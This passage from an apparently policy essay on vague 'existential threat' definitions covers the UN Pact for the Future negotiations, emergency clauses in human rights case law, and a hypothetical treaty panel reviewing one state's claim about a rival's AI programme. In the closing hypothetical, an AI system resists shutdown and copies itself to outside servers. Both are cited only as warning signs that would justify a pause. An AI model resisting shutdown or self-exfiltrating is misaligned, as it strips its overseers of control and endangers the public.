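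- Without a clear end, the platform could create a "permanent emergency" or expand into other bodies' work.

Some of these objections contradict one another, and Hoffman does not always name the governments he attributes them to. For the first objection, he predicts what developing countries and China would probably argue.

Negotiators revised the proposal four times in 2024 for the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement on UN reform.

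| Text | What the Secretary-General could do | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|
| January draft | Develop procedures and convene a platform | Full respect for sovereignty |
| May draft | Convene a separate platform for each shock | A finite period |
| July draft | Develop procedures in consultation with states | National "ownership and consent"; criteria for starting and ending; no interference with the Security Council |
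| August draft | Present procedures for states to consider | An armed conflict is not a shock "by itself" |
| Adopted in September | "Consider approaches" to a stronger response | "Existing authorities" only |

The final text, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, drops the platform but keeps a broad definition of a complex global shock in Action 54. The shock must severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries as well as people, but the definition still has no numerical threshold.

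States therefore accepted a vague definition once almost no power depended on it. This was only one negotiation, and some of the objections were about duplication or money. But the power they removed was little more than the power to call a meeting, so they would be even less likely to let anyone order inspections or sanctions based on an equally vague term.

Some governments were still uneasy. Russia proposed an amendment about UN intervention in matters within a state's "domestic jurisdiction". The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. Because the vote was procedural, it is weak evidence of how many states would accept intervention. Two weeks later, the United States stated that the Pact did not create or change any legal rights or obligations,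 according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024).

Progress since then has been modest. According to *Action 54(a)*, the United Nations' tracking page for the commitment, officials set up an internal task team and wrote a short paper on definitions and existing mechanisms in the first half of 2025. They planned to consult governments late that year. Guterres also promised to finish operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*.

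UN News (2026) reported that Guterres set up a task force on the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, after tanker traffic there had fallen by more than 90%. This supports the objection that he could already convene people in a crisis. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) proposes ten flagship commitments for governments to promote before they review the Pact in 2028, and Action 54 is not among them.

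### Emergency clauses in human rights law

Human rights law has long given governments a serious power under an open-ended definition. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both let a government suspend some rights during a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". Neither treaty lists the possible causes or sets a minimum number of deaths, but both limit what the government may do. Its measures must be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", it must notify the other parties and give reasons, and it may never suspend certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured.

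The best-known test comes from the *Greek Case* (1969). Army officers had seized power in Greece in 1967 and claimed that a communist takeover was near. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the European Court, required an emergency to meet four conditions:

1. It is actual or imminent.
2. It affects the whole nation.
3. It threatens the organised life of the community.
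4. Normal measures are plainly inadequate.

The Commission examined the evidence and found no such emergency, but its review could not end the abuse. Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, and the officers stayed in power until 1974.

The European Court has seldom questioned whether an emergency exists. It gives governments a wide "margin of appreciation" because it considers them closer to events than foreign judges are. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted that Britain had faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although no other party to the convention had suspended rights in response. It also accepted that an emergency could last for years and need not endanger the state's institutions. A threat to the "life of the nation" could therefore fall well short of threatening the nation's survival, and the meaning of "existential"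 could widen in the same way. In 2021 the Court did reject an emergency that Armenia had declared over protests in 2008, apparently for the first time.

The judges have been stricter about what governments do during an emergency. Britain had detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial while leaving British suspects free. Its highest court found this disproportionate and discriminatory in 2004, and the European Court agreed in 2009. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court accepted that there was an emergency in south-east Turkey but ruled that it did not justify holding a man for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge.

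The UN Human Rights Committee has also refused to take a government's word that an emergency exists. Uruguay's military rulers had banned many opponents from politics for 15 years and said that everyone knew about the country's emergency. In 1981 the Committee held that the government had to explain the facts in detail.

Review can be slow. The British detentions began in December 2001, and the two rulings came three years and more than seven years later.

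A treaty on existential risk should defer to governments less than the European Court does. The Court defers to them because they know conditions in their own country, but a government making claims about a rival's data centres lacks that advantage and has a motive to exaggerate.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

A drafter has to decide which measures can start before anyone reviews them. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the extra harm from waiting for a review if it is, and *W* the harm from acting if it is not. Acting first does less expected harm when

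p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + L)

If acting on a false alarm would do a ninth as much harm as delaying a response to a real threat, acting first makes sense when the probability that the threat is real is above 10%. If it would do nine times as much harm, the probability has to exceed 90%. A three-day pause in training an AI system is probably an example of the first case, and an air strike of the second.

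The formula assumes that the measure would work and that a review would reach the right answer. It is also dangerous, because if *L* is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify an air strike, the reasoning Hobson and Corry fear. The treaty should therefore prohibit some responses whatever the estimate, just as human rights law prohibits torture even in an emergency.

The other safeguards would take different amounts of time. The periods below are rough estimates.

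| Safeguard | What the treaty would require | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Graded duties | Reporting for any plausible risk, a short pause for an acute threat, and sanctions only after a vote of states | None for a report; weeks or months for sanctions |
| Time limits | Each measure ends on a set date unless the body that approved it renews it on fresh evidence | None at the start, but a measure could lapse during the danger |
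| Public reasons | A published statement of the danger and the evidence, with secret material going only to reviewers | Hours for a summary, days for a full statement |
| Necessity and proportionality | An explanation of why milder measures would fail and why the benefit justifies the harm | A day or two for a pause, longer for sanctions |
| Independent review | A panel or court that can cancel the measure | None if it follows a pause; weeks if it must come before an inspection |

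Graded duties save the most time, because the quickest measures also do the least harm if they prove mistaken. Review after the event works for a pause, because people can lift it. It is a poor safeguard for an inspection, because inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, and a worse one for the use of force. The panel would also need a deadline, because a ruling after three years would be useless to a company whose project had stopped in the meantime.

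### A rival's AI programme

Suppose country A tells the treaty's members that country B's AI programme is an existential threat. A's intelligence service believes that B is training a system that could automate AI research, and that some of B's engineers doubt they could control it. B replies that A's companies are training similar systems and that A wants to protect its lead, which could be true even if A's warning is also true.

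If the treaty covered anything that threatened humanity's potential and included Kohler's right to compel other states, state A could find that state B posed such a threat and impose sanctions at once. B could make the same finding about A and retaliate, and both would claim to be protecting humanity.

Under the safeguards, A's complaint would at first oblige B only to preserve its training records and answer questions. A would have to publish a summary of its reasons and give the secret evidence to a panel with no members from either country. The panel would have three days to decide whether there was an identified route to catastrophe. It might accept evidence that the system had resisted a shutdown, but would need more than evidence that the system was capable.

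If the panel found an acute threat, it could order a 14-day pause in the training run. The same order should apply to every comparable run, including those in A. Britain lost its detention case partly because it had treated foreigners more harshly than citizens who posed a similar danger, and a treaty likewise needs to treat states equally when they pose a similar danger. Equal treatment would also discourage false alarms, because A could not stop its rival without stopping its own companies.

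An inspection would need a further ruling that B's records could not settle the question. If the inspectors found nothing, the pause would lapse on day 14. If they confirmed the danger, the parties could vote to extend the pause, but they could approve sanctions only in a later vote. The treaty would give A no right to use force, and the UN Charter's rules on self-defence and Security Council authorisation would still apply.

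Three days would be too long to wait if the system had already begun copying itself to outside servers. For an observable loss of control like this, the treaty could let the panel's chair order a pause within hours and have the full panel review the order by the third day. The pause would not stop copies already made, so B would also have to tell other governments what it knew about them.

B might refuse to pause or to admit inspectors. The panel could count the refusal as evidence against B but not as proof, since B might be hiding ordinary military secrets. If B were a major power, sanctions might not make it comply, and A might decide to act alone. The safeguards couldn't prevent that, but A would find it harder to claim it was acting for humanity if an independent panel had examined its evidence and disagreed.
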